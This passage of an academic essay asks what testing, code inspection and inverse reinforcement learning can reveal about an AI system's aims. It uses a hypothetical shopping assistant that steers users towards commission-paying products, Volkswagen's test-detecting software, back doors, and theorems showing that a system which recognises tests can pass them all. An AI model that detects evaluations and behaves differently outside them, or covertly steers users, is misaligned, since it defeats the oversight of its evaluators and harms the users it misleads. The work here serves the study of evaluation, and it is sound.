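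Most social media users have probably heard of "the algorithm", but this does not tell them what it favours. In a 2016 follow-up, Eslami and colleagues collected ten *folk theories*, users' informal explanations of how the feed chose posts. Some users thought it favoured the friends they interacted with most, while others thought it favoured whatever was popular with everybody. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why particular posts appeared in their feed. Nadia Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed TikTok users who believed that the app suppressed posts from people with certain social identities, including race and body size. Users who see only their own feeds can hardly test such a theory about the system's values.

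Combining many people's observations helps. Suppose the shopping assistant steers one conversation in 20 towards a product that pays commission. A shopper who has five conversations with it has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of never getting a steered one, and she might not recognise one if she did. A tester who holds 200 conversations has about a 1 in 28,500 chance of missing the behaviour. But this assumes that the steering happens at random. If the assistant steers only customers with a long history of impulsive purchases, a tester who opens 200 new accounts will miss it every time. She needs tests that cover the circumstances that trigger the steering, and she may not know what those are.

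### Volkswagen's emissions software

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that behaved differently during emissions tests. American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, where the wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. It ran the pollution controls fully during tests, so the cars met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog, but it cut the controls back on the road.

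In the first half of 2013, engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers.

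The engineers had only black-box access and never read the software, but they could still show that laboratory tests were a bad guide to how the cars behaved. Their measurements did not show that anybody intended this. Faulty parts or unusual driving conditions might have explained the gap, and Volkswagen offered regulators explanations of this kind for more than a year after the engineers' report came out in May 2014. It recalled about half a million cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. After regulators threatened not to approve the next year's models, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had programmed the cars to cheat.

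Moritz Contag and colleagues (2017) later examined the engine software and found code that compared the distance a car had covered over time with the profiles of the official test cycles. An armrest has several innocent uses, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for software to recognise an emissions test and let the car pollute more the rest of the time. Such a feature is much more likely if the designers had one particular purpose than if they had any other, so it is excellent evidence of intention. Hand-written software may therefore reveal more about its designers than a bench does, once somebody can read it.

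### Changes after the verdict

A manufacturer can also change software after someone has examined it. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that employees had used a software update to make cars already on the road better at detecting tests, while telling regulators and customers that the update was an improvement. A car examined before a service visit could have left with different software and looked exactly the same.

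Frequent changes also make review harder even when nobody is cheating. Kroll explains that software teams once followed a sequence borrowed from construction: they settled the requirements, then built the product, and did not officially go back. Most now work in cycles and revise the requirements as they learn from each version. The software and its specification therefore both keep changing, and an outsider may never have fixed versions of the two to compare.

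Councils can change benches, but they have to send somebody to each one, and the people who sit there will probably notice. The owner of an online assistant can change it for every user at once. The owner can also keep an exact copy of every earlier version, and a program from 1990 can still run exactly as it did then, whereas a bench from 1990 has rusted. If a regulator wanted to know how the assistant treated shoppers last March, the company could in principle restart the March version with the March catalogue and ask it about kettles. Shoppers can't do this because they never had a copy. Remote updates are therefore a serious obstacle for shoppers, but a fairly minor one for anybody with access to well-kept archives.

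### Rules that nobody wrote

Volkswagen's software revealed something about its designers because people wrote its rules. Walmsley (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that in older AI systems, humans wrote the rules and supplied the data, and the computer applied the rules. In machine learning, humans supply the data and the computer works out rules that fit it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) write in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that a deep learning system (one built from many layers of simple connected units) "essentially derives its own method of decision-making". Neither its developer nor its operator knows in advance what rule it will apply to a new case.

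Walmsley gives two examples of how this can mislead observers about designers. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and Google Translate used to translate the Turkish for "o is a doctor" as "he is a doctor" and "o is a nurse" as "she is a nurse", because it had learned from millions of web texts that contain the same stereotypes. Amazon developed a tool for shortlisting job applicants that learned to mark down CVs containing words relating to women, because it had learned from the CVs of past applicants and employees, most of whom were men. An observer who treated these systems like benches would wrongly conclude that their designers wanted to keep women out of certain jobs.

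Stereotyped translations are weak evidence that a system's designers wanted to spread stereotypes, because the training data can produce them whether or not the designers wanted them. Suppose an observer gives such translations a probability of 0.95 if the designers wanted to spread stereotypes, and 0.85 if they never checked for them. Even if she started out thinking that both were equally likely, by Bayes's rule the translations would raise her probability that the designers wanted stereotypes from 50% to only 53%. To learn about their intentions from the output, she would have to work back through the rule the system had learned, the data and scoring that produced the rule, and the choices people made about both. At each step, several different causes could have had the same effect.

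Designers' responses to a known fault are better evidence of their values than the fault itself. Google began to offer both masculine and feminine translations, and Amazon scrapped its hiring tool. If either company had learned of the bias and left it alone for years, an observer could reasonably have concluded that it didn't much care about the bias, but not that it had planned it.

Hand-written programs can also do things that nobody intended, as ordinary bugs show, and Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that even simple rules can interact in ways that are hard to follow. But a programmer who finds a bug can usually trace it to an instruction and ask who wrote it. If a trained model leans towards expensive kettles, the tendency may be spread over billions of weights, and no one chose any of them individually.

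### What it means for a system to be opaque

Philosophers have tried to sort out the different obstacles described above, and their usual starting point is *epistemic opacity*. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowing whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if she could not know them all, given the kind of being she is. The software behind the assistant is opaque to the shopper but may not be to the programmer, and it would become less opaque to the shopper if she got the code and learned to read it. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, which do too many calculations too fast for any person or group to check them all.

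Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that people can examine a record of the calculation afterwards, so its speed isn't the problem. But the record may take more than a lifetime to read, and someone who had checked every step might still not understand how the steps together produced the result. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations at all.

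*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, people's lack of technical skill, and the way machine learning works at the scale where it is useful. A shopper faces all three. The company keeps its ranking software and commission contracts private, she probably couldn't read the software if it were public, and even an expert couldn't tell from the model's weights why it picked the £46 kettle.

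Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Publishing the code, or showing it to a regulator in confidence, addresses secrecy. People who can't read code also need education or someone competent to read it for them. Neither disclosure nor education makes a learned rule intelligible. *Seeing without knowing*, a paper on the limits of transparency, warns against equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it.

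When machine learning itself makes a system opaque, developers can use a simpler kind of model whose rules people can follow, often with some loss of performance, or try to explain the complicated one. Creel describes an explanation method called LIME, which its developers designed to work with any classifier. For one decision at a time, LIME tests how the system responds to similar inputs, then fits a much simpler formula to those responses. Applied to the assistant, it might show that a kettle's chances rose with the length of its description and hardly changed with its price. This would be a useful clue, but the formula holds only for similar cases, and it describes a pattern in the answers without showing how the model produced them.

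Creel leaves secrecy and lack of skill aside to concentrate on systems that remain opaque to skilled people with full access. She divides transparency into three kinds according to what such a person knows:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm, or high-level rule, the system follows. Climate models often lack it, because programmers have added so many local fixes to make the parts work together that the whole no longer follows the tidy scheme its makers set out.
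- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation in two standard software packages found coding errors that the field had not known about, although scientists had been relying on both packages.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and input data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data stored on a telescope carried by a balloon, for example, and nobody could discover that by reading the program.

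Having one kind does not guarantee the others. An engineer at the shopping company may understand how the program multiplies and adds the model's weights but have no idea what rule for choosing kettles those weights implement. A log of one conversation might show that the £31 kettle was missing from the catalogue that afternoon, which would rule out favouritism in that instance without revealing the rule.

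None of the three kinds of knowledge includes what anyone intended. Someone who had all three would know how the assistant ranks kettles, but might not know whether its makers wanted it to rank them that way. To find out, she would need the company's design documents and internal messages, so she most needs a remedy for the company's secrecy.

### Kroll's objection

Kroll thinks that calling systems inscrutable excuses their owners too easily. He argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people build each one for a purpose and somebody decides that it serves that purpose well enough to be used. That person must have had reasons, and we can ask for them. On this view, critics who complain that they can't understand an algorithm should look at the people who chose it instead of how it works. If outsiders can't find out what a system is for, it is because its owners have the power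 to withhold that information.

Kroll describes two ways of understanding a system without following its internal workings. The first, *intensional* understanding, comes from studying its goals and design. Investigators can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the finished system meets the requirements. In fields such as aviation, engineers already prepare documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. The second, *extensional* understanding, comes from measuring what goes in, what comes out and what happens to people as a result. If a company can do neither because it trained a model on whatever data it had and never asked what the model should capture, Kroll calls this malpractice rather than a sign that the model can't be understood.

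This is a strong reply to any company that says it cannot know what its own product does. It also points to evidence that would be hard to find for a bench. A company that operates software usually measures it constantly, and an observer can learn a good deal about what the company wants from the measures it chooses. If the shopping company judges each new version of its assistant by commission per conversation, and has never recorded how many kettles customers send back, an observer who learns this hardly needs to see the code to tell what the company wants.

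The reply is weaker for the shopper. Kroll himself says that people who need information about the design process for review generally can't get it. Telling her that she lacks this information because of the company's power, not the technology, may help her decide whom to blame, but it won't help her choose a kettle.

Measurement is better at finding harm than at finding the intent behind it. Kroll discusses COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate the risk that an arrested person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. This disparity is not necessarily evidence of a racist design, because it follows mathematically when arrest rates differ between groups and a given score must mean the same risk for everyone.

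An invented example shows why. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will be arrested again, and that the system labels 50 people high-risk, 30 of them correctly. In a second group of 100, 30 will be arrested again, and the system labels 30 people high-risk, 18 of them correctly. The label means the same in both groups, because 60% of the people who get it are arrested again. The system also identifies 60% of future arrestees in each group (30 of 50 and 18 of 30). But among people who would not be arrested again, it wrongly labels 40% in the first group (20 of 50) and only 17% in the second (12 of 70).

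The audit was still worth doing because it revealed an injustice that people had not noticed, and somebody now has to decide whether to tolerate it. But a designer who was indifferent to race and only insisted that scores mean the same thing for each race could have produced the same numbers as a bigot.

Another difficulty, less pressing when Kroll wrote in 2018, is that his argument works best for systems with a definite purpose, such as scoring loan applications. The developer of a general language model judges it fit for an enormous range of uses and may never have thought about kettles. Somebody at the shopping company presumably decided that the model would make a good shopping assistant, but perhaps after trying it for only an afternoon. Their reasons exist, as Kroll says they must, but may explain very little of what the assistant does.

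### Whether people are any easier to read

A different objection is that the complaint holds algorithms to an unfair standard. Zerilli and colleagues point out that human decisions are opaque as well. People who decide on loans or bail rely on hunches and first impressions they are not fully aware of. They are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing plausible reasons afterwards. When a judge explains a decision, she offers a justification, not a description of what happened in her brain. If we accept that from judges, it is unclear why an algorithm should have to expose its inner workings.

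People recognized opacity in Humphreys's sense before computers existed. Crooked Timber (2026), a group blog by academics, gives the example of "sympathy", an old term for natural and psychological mechanisms whose beginning and end people could see but whose workings they could not. People may also overestimate how well they understand how others make decisions. According to the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, this is why we worry more about opaque algorithms than about opaque people (Young, 2022).

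Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces that argument to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The second premise seems doubtful even if the first is true. Two advisers can be equally hard to read while only one could easily be made clearer. For example, it is reasonable to ask an AI assistant's owner to log everything it does, but not to ask the same of a person. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations.

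The objection is right that a shopper should not assume she would be better off with a human salesperson, who may also earn commission and whose brain she can't inspect either. But she and the salesperson are both human, so she can predict the salesperson's behaviour fairly well by imagining what she would do if she were paid extra to sell the £46 kettle. It is much less clear that she can learn anything by imagining herself in the position of a language model.

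More importantly, the objection compares AI systems with human decision-makers, whereas the claim at issue compares them with physical objects as evidence about their designers. Designers are equally hard to read whether they make benches or models, but an observer can work out their intentions more easily from a bench, which is fairly transparent, than from a trained model, which is itself opaque. Zerilli and colleagues recommend explaining an algorithm's decisions as we explain a person's, in terms of beliefs and desires. This might make an AI assistant's advice easier to understand and challenge, but the explanation would describe the assistant's desires, and its makers' desires may have been quite different. Von Eschenbach (2021) maintains in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* that opacity is also a reason to withhold trust, which is a separate question.

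### What is easier with software

Software is in some ways easier to study than objects or people. Its owner can copy it exactly, record everything it does and test it millions of times. Kroll notes that computers are deterministic machines, so engineers who take the trouble can make even a program that uses random numbers fully reproducible. A fresh copy of an AI assistant also has no memory of the last test, whereas a salesperson remembers the previous customer and may notice that somebody is testing her. But software can also be written to detect when it is being tested, as in the Volkswagen case.

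These advantages allow an experiment that no historian could have run on Moses's Long Island parkways, because it would have required a second Long Island where the buses carried different passengers. The company could take two copies of the assistant and ask each one to recommend a kettle 10,000 times, with the same catalogue and the same wording. In one copy the seller of the £46 kettle pays commission, and in the other the seller of the £31 kettle does. Suppose the first copy recommends the £46 kettle 61% of the time and the second 48% of the time. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large over so many trials, and the copies differ only in who pays, so the company would know that commission sways the advice, even if no one could find the rule in the weights.

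An outsider usually can't run this experiment because she can't change who pays. She can vary her questions and compare answers with other users, which is worth doing but rules out fewer explanations. So the claim that digital systems are harder to judge is largely true for ordinary users, mostly because owners withhold information. Owners or lawmakers could change that. For investigators with full access, the claim is often false of hand-written software, which may record its makers' aims more precisely than steel or concrete can.

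Even full access to a trained model does not fully reveal what its designers intended, and how much this matters depends on what it means for a design to have values. If Klenk is right that an object's values depend on what it affords, the opacity of training is a less serious obstacle, since the experiment with the two copies directly measures what the assistant leads people to buy. On Van de Poel's account, it also matters whether the designers intended the value and whether the system serves it because they did. A million tests could show that the assistant favours sellers who pay without showing whether the company wanted this, the model's developer caused it by accident, or the raters who scored its answers just liked an enthusiastic tone.

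## What behaviour alone can prove about a system's aims

Tests of the shopping assistant might show what it aims at, even if they can't show what its makers intended. Here a system's *aim* means whatever its behaviour tends to maximise, such as the shopper's satisfaction or the company's commission. The word implies nothing about consciousness or desire. An observer who knew the assistant's aim could predict how it would treat the next shopper or handle a new catalogue.

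Two versions of the assistant could have different aims. One recommends whichever product is best for the shopper, and the other whichever pays the most commission. If the best kettle also pays the most commission, both versions recommend it. If the same were true of every type of product in the catalogue, the two versions would always give the same advice, and a tester would learn no more about the aim from a billion conversations than from ten. Statisticians would say that the aim is not *identifiable* from such data, meaning that no amount of data of that kind would single it out. The tester needs a different kind of data, which a single product could provide, such as the £31 kettle that is as good as the £46 one and pays no commission, provided that she asks about kettles.

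This is the same underdetermination that Klenk found in design intentions. For behaviour, though, researchers have proved theorems about how far it goes.

### One behaviour, many rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and a computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which is mathematically related to inverse planning, starts from the behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. The behaviour is a *policy*, a rule for what the agent does in every situation.

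In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best possible one. Even assuming that the policy is the best one for some reward function, they found that a large set of reward functions fits. The set always includes the function that assigns zero to everything, because if nothing earns any reward, no behaviour is better than any other. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find that function efficiently, but the researchers chose to prefer wide margins without any support from the behaviour itself.

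Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classified the differences between reward functions that behaviour cannot reveal. These differences stay hidden even when the world has finitely many situations and the observer has unlimited data and a correct theory of how the agent turns rewards into choices.

One kind is harmless. Attach any number Φ(s) to each situation s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by an action a as follows:

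R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Suppose Φ is 5 when the shopper has a product page open and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Opening the page then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the assistant's reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which discounts to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at the time of opening, so the two cancel. An assistant with this bonus and one without it would behave identically with any catalogue. A shopper therefore has no reason to ask whether the assistant values open product pages for their own sake, though a philosopher might want to know.

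The second kind involves chance and can do harm. Suppose shoppers return half of the kettles they buy, whether they choose the £31 kettle or the £46 one. An assistant that earns 1 point for every kettle kept would average half a point per sale, as would one that earns 1 point for every kettle returned. While the return rate stays at a half, nobody can tell the two assistants apart. Then the £31 kettle improves, and shoppers keep it 90% of the time. The first assistant would now average 0.9 points per sale by recommending it and 0.5 by recommending the £46 kettle. The second would average 0.1 and 0.5, so it steers shoppers to the worse kettle.

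Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any pattern of expected rewards, however perverse, some reward function fits all the behaviour from the first environment and produces that pattern wherever the second environment works differently. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If they depend only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

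An erratic agent can reveal more than a perfect one. A perfect agent shows which option its reward function ranks first, but not by how much. Suppose instead that an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how consistent it is. If it picks the £31 kettle four times as often as the £46 one, the difference in value multiplied by β must be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. Language models also choose partly at random, but the calculation works only if the randomness follows the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues point out that real behaviour seldom fits such assumptions exactly.

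Observing the agent in several environments helps more. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity that comes only from how the reward is written, such as doubling every number, from ambiguity that better experiments could remove. If the experimenter can place the agent in any environment, the paper's algorithm removes the second kind to within an error ε. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of situations, so doubling d adds a fixed number of environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) assumes an agent whose choices are partly random in a known way, and shows that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to determine the reward apart from an added constant.

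A company that owns the assistant could create such environments by swapping which sellers pay commission. An outsider mostly has to wait for such changes to happen in the market.

### Telling aims from mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how competently the agent pursues its reward. If the assistant recommends the £46 kettle when the £31 one is just as good, it may be competently pursuing commission, or it may be trying to serve the shopper and failing because an enthusiastic product description misled it.

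In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner may ignore the reward function and produce the given policy regardless. An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't rule out any reward function. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the theorem applies to any agent.

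Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out silly ones, such as a planner that ignores its reward, though most people would expect it to. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and find that the silly explanations are among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that carries out the observed policy. Another rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does. These are simple because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and they contain hardly anything else.

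Preferring the simplest explanation also can't distinguish an aim from its opposite. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner of an assistant that serves shoppers well, we get an assistant that aims to harm shoppers but plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what would harm them. It gives the same advice as the original in every conversation, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

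The theorems assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation wouldn't help. They depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which a favourite explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are considerably longer than the silly ones. A sensible account of human shoppers would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what they will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine.

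Inferring aims from behaviour requires assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People often agree about each other's aims, so they must share some of these assumptions, such as that hardly anyone reliably does the opposite of what they want. It is less clear which ones to use for a language model. A salesperson who recommended whichever kettle had the longest description would look corrupt or very strange, but in a language model that could be an ordinary mistake.

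The theorem is probably a bigger problem for someone who wants to blame the assistant than for someone who wants to use it to buy a kettle. An observer with the complete policy would know what the assistant recommends to every shopper in every situation the policy covers, and the harmful but incompetent version makes the same recommendations as the helpful one. On Klenk's account of embodied value, that might be all the observer needs. But nobody has the complete policy, and real testers have only a sample of conversations.

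### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a tester checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations between shoppers and the assistant and finds no answer skewed towards commission. The true rate of conversations with skewed answers could still be above zero. If that rate were p, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The tester can therefore put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the rate. If the assistant holds 10 million conversations a year, up to about 10,000 of them could still contain skewed answers.

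She may also want to know which of two versions she has been testing. Suppose the honest version never skews an answer, and the commission-serving version does so in one of every 10,000 conversations. The commission-serving version then passes all 3,000 tests with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.74. If she initially thought the two equally likely, her probability that she has the honest version rises only to 1/(1 + 0.74), or 57%. It would reach 73% after 10,000 clean conversations and about 95% after 30,000.

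These figures overstate what the tester can show unless she recognises every skewed answer and the company leaves the assistant unchanged while she works. The bound also applies only to the average over all shoppers, so it could hold even if one shopper in 1,000 got bad advice every time.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues make the same point about software in general in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). However many inputs an analyst tests, she can't be certain what a program would do with an untested one, even if it differs only very slightly. Just forty yes-or-no facts about a shopper allow about a trillion combinations. Programmers have exploited this limit on testing by planting *back doors*, hidden code that changes a program's behaviour only when somebody supplies a secret input. Kroll and colleagues cite unauthorised code that went unnoticed for years in a line of Juniper network security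 products, despite expert review.

Testing reveals even less about a system's aims if the system can tell a test from real use, as Volkswagen's engine software could. If the commission-serving version recognises every test and behaves honestly in all of them, it always passes, just as the honest version does. The tester's estimate of the chance that the system is honest stays at 50% whether she runs 3,000 tests or 3 million, because her results show only how it behaves in tests.

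A system can benefit from recognising tests even if it misses some. Suppose it recognises 99% of them and skews one answer in 100 in conversations it takes to be real. It mistakes about 30 of the 3,000 tests for real conversations, so it passes them all with probability 0.99³⁰, which is again 0.74. The tester would draw the same conclusion as before, even though this version gives shoppers nearly 100 times as many skewed answers.

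Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem about *alignment*, which here means how far an AI system's aims match those its developers or users want. He makes three assumptions: the evaluator sees behaviour in only finitely many interactions, systems may respond to cues that accompany testing, and at least two possible aims lead to the same behaviour in the tests but different behaviour outside them. It follows that no analysis of the test results can tell those two aims apart. An unusual style of question would be enough of a cue, even if nobody intended it as a signal and the system did not understand that it was being tested.

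The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two aims agree on every test, it is hardly surprising that the tests can't separate them. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that this is not a universal impossibility result, and that tests can still find faults and show how a system copes with known difficulties.

A second result in the same paper is more useful to testers. The less information the cues carry about whether a conversation is a test, the less the system's behaviour can differ between testing and use. For example, if the best possible guesser could tell the two apart 51% of the time, against 50% by chance, the rate of skewed answers could differ by at most 2 percentage points. So it is worth making tests look like ordinary conversations, although a 2-point difference across 10 million conversations could still mean 200,000 more with skewed answers than the tests predicted.

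### Rice's theorem and programs that people can check

When running a program can't settle how it behaves, inspecting it with another program won't always settle the question either, as Kroll and colleagues explain. A theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953 shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does.

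Suppose somebody wrote a perfect detector of commission-serving software. Take any program X, and build a shopping assistant that first runs X and, only if X finishes, starts favouring sellers who pay commission. Running the detector on this assistant would reveal whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every X, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a single detector that works on all programs, but it allows a detector that sometimes returns "don't know", and it allows a proof about one particular program. For a language model that writes answers of limited length, the real obstacle is the number of possible questions, not Rice's theorem. Such a model always finishes, so in principle a computer could try it on every question. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 pieces,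 more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In response to Rice, Kroll and colleagues recommend that developers design programs to be easy to check from the start. Publishing the code is not enough. Heartbleed, a programming error that threatened the security of most internet users, sat in public code for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it. Some programming languages make that type of error impossible. Developers can also use *software verification*, which proves mathematically that a program has a given property whatever its input. Aircraft makers use it for some of their software, though fully verifying a program is expensive and takes specialists.

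Proof and testing also work well together. If an analyst can prove that the ranking software sorts shoppers into 12 budget bands and ignores everything else about them, then 12 tests, one for each band, cover every possible shopper.

The shopping company could take this advice by giving the ranking to a small conventional program and keeping the commission figures on a separate system. A verifier could then prove that changing who pays commission never changes the ranking. Before shoppers arrive, the company could also publish a *cryptographic commitment*, a kind of digital seal on the ranking rule. It could later prove that it had applied that rule to everyone, without making the rule public. This would be good protection against a company that secretly swaps its software after an inspection.

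It wouldn't prove that the rule was good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objects that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. A ranking that provably ignores commission may still favour the sellers who pay it, for instance because they write better product descriptions. A proof about the ranking program also wouldn't cover the language model, which could describe the £46 kettle more warmly than the £31 one ranked above it. Checkable design works best when people can divide a system into small parts with definite jobs, and they can't do that with a language model.

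### What narrows the field

Even if nobody designed a system to be checkable, testers can do much better than random sampling by choosing cases in which the candidate aims conflict. Suppose the interests of shopper and company conflict in one conversation in 100, and the commission-serving version skews its answer in one conflict in 100, which gives the earlier rate of one skewed answer in 10,000. A tester who writes 300 conversations that all contain a conflict will catch this version about 95% of the time, because the chance of seeing no skewed answer is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 0.05. If she sees none, her probability for the honest version rises from 50% to 95%. She would need about 30,000 random conversations to do as well.

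Careful choice also lets her separate several aims at once. Suppose she controls a test catalogue with two equally good kettles, and considers four possible aims. Each would lead the assistant to recommend the following kettle:

| Possible aim | £31 kettle pays commission, £46 kettle has the warmer description | £46 kettle pays commission, £31 kettle has the warmer description |
|---|---|---|
| Find the shopper the best buy | £31 | £31 |
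| Earn commission | £31 | £46 |
| Sell the dearer product | £46 | £46 |
| Follow the warmer description | £46 | £31 |

Every row is different, so two kinds of test case are enough to separate all four if the assistant is consistent. But an assistant that always recommends the cheapest kettle would also pass as honest, even though it would recommend a leaky one if that were the cheapest. The observer of the bench had the same problem because she hadn't thought of shared seating. Chosen cases can rule out only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of, and they lose their value if the system treats them differently from real conversations.

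Knowing how developers built the system also changes which aims were plausible before any testing. If the company trained the assistant to maximise commission per conversation, an observer might initially give the honest version only a 10% probability. The same 300 clean tests would then raise it to 69% instead of 95%. Kroll recommends asking developers for the reasons behind their choices, and their answers can supply some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't. Suppose the developer's records show that the model prefers longer descriptions even when neither seller pays anything. A lean towards the £46 kettle then looks more like a mistake than an attempt to earn commission.

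Internal evidence could in principle go further than either. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns observers who have only the policy, and two systems with the same policy may compute it in different ways. White-box access is never worse than black-box access, as Kroll and colleagues observe, because a tester who has it can run all the same tests and also see which inputs are likely to change the output. If she found that the assistant's software checks a shopper's purchase history, she would know to vary that history in her tests.

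Santos-Grueiro cautions that nobody has yet established how to tell whether an internal feature of a trained model corresponds to a robust aim or only to a superficial habit. Suppose investigators find activations in the assistant that track whether a seller pays commission. An honest assistant might also need these activations to tell shoppers about the commission. But if suppressing them made the assistant recommend the £31 kettle instead of the £46 one, the investigators would have good evidence that commission was influencing its advice in those conversations.

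## Experiments that measure the values of language models

Researchers have tried most of these approaches on language models. They have made models choose between outcomes, analysed hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations, compared answers with developers' published rules, and searched models for behaviours that other researchers had planted. These experiments measure a model's dispositions, but they usually reveal much less, and sometimes nothing, about what the developers wanted.

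### Forced choices between outcomes

The most direct method is to offer a model two outcomes and make it pick one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented pairs of descriptions to 23 models, which could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapping the order of the options because some models favour one letter, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

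They then checked whether one scale of value could explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the standard function that converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If x is 1 point better than y on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers find the averages and variances that best fit some of the choices, then test how well those numbers predict the others.

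The predictions were better for more capable models, and these models' choices were also more consistent. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

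The result that attracted the most attention concerned the value of lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b for each country, where N is the number of lives saved, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. Such ratios can look more dramatic than the underlying differences in utility. If both curves have a slope a of 1, a ratio of ten to one requires a gap between them of ln 10, or about 2.3 points of utility, and if the slope is 0.5, the gap is only about 1.15 points.

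Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted this ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, whichever company made them, and they suspect the cause is overlap in the companies' training text. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a similar convergence among twenty models from ten providers. The models had to perform the tasks they chose instead of just naming them, and all twenty had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks. As with Robert Moses's bus ban, a preference found in every company's models is poor evidence of what one company wanted.

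### Whether the answers survive a different question

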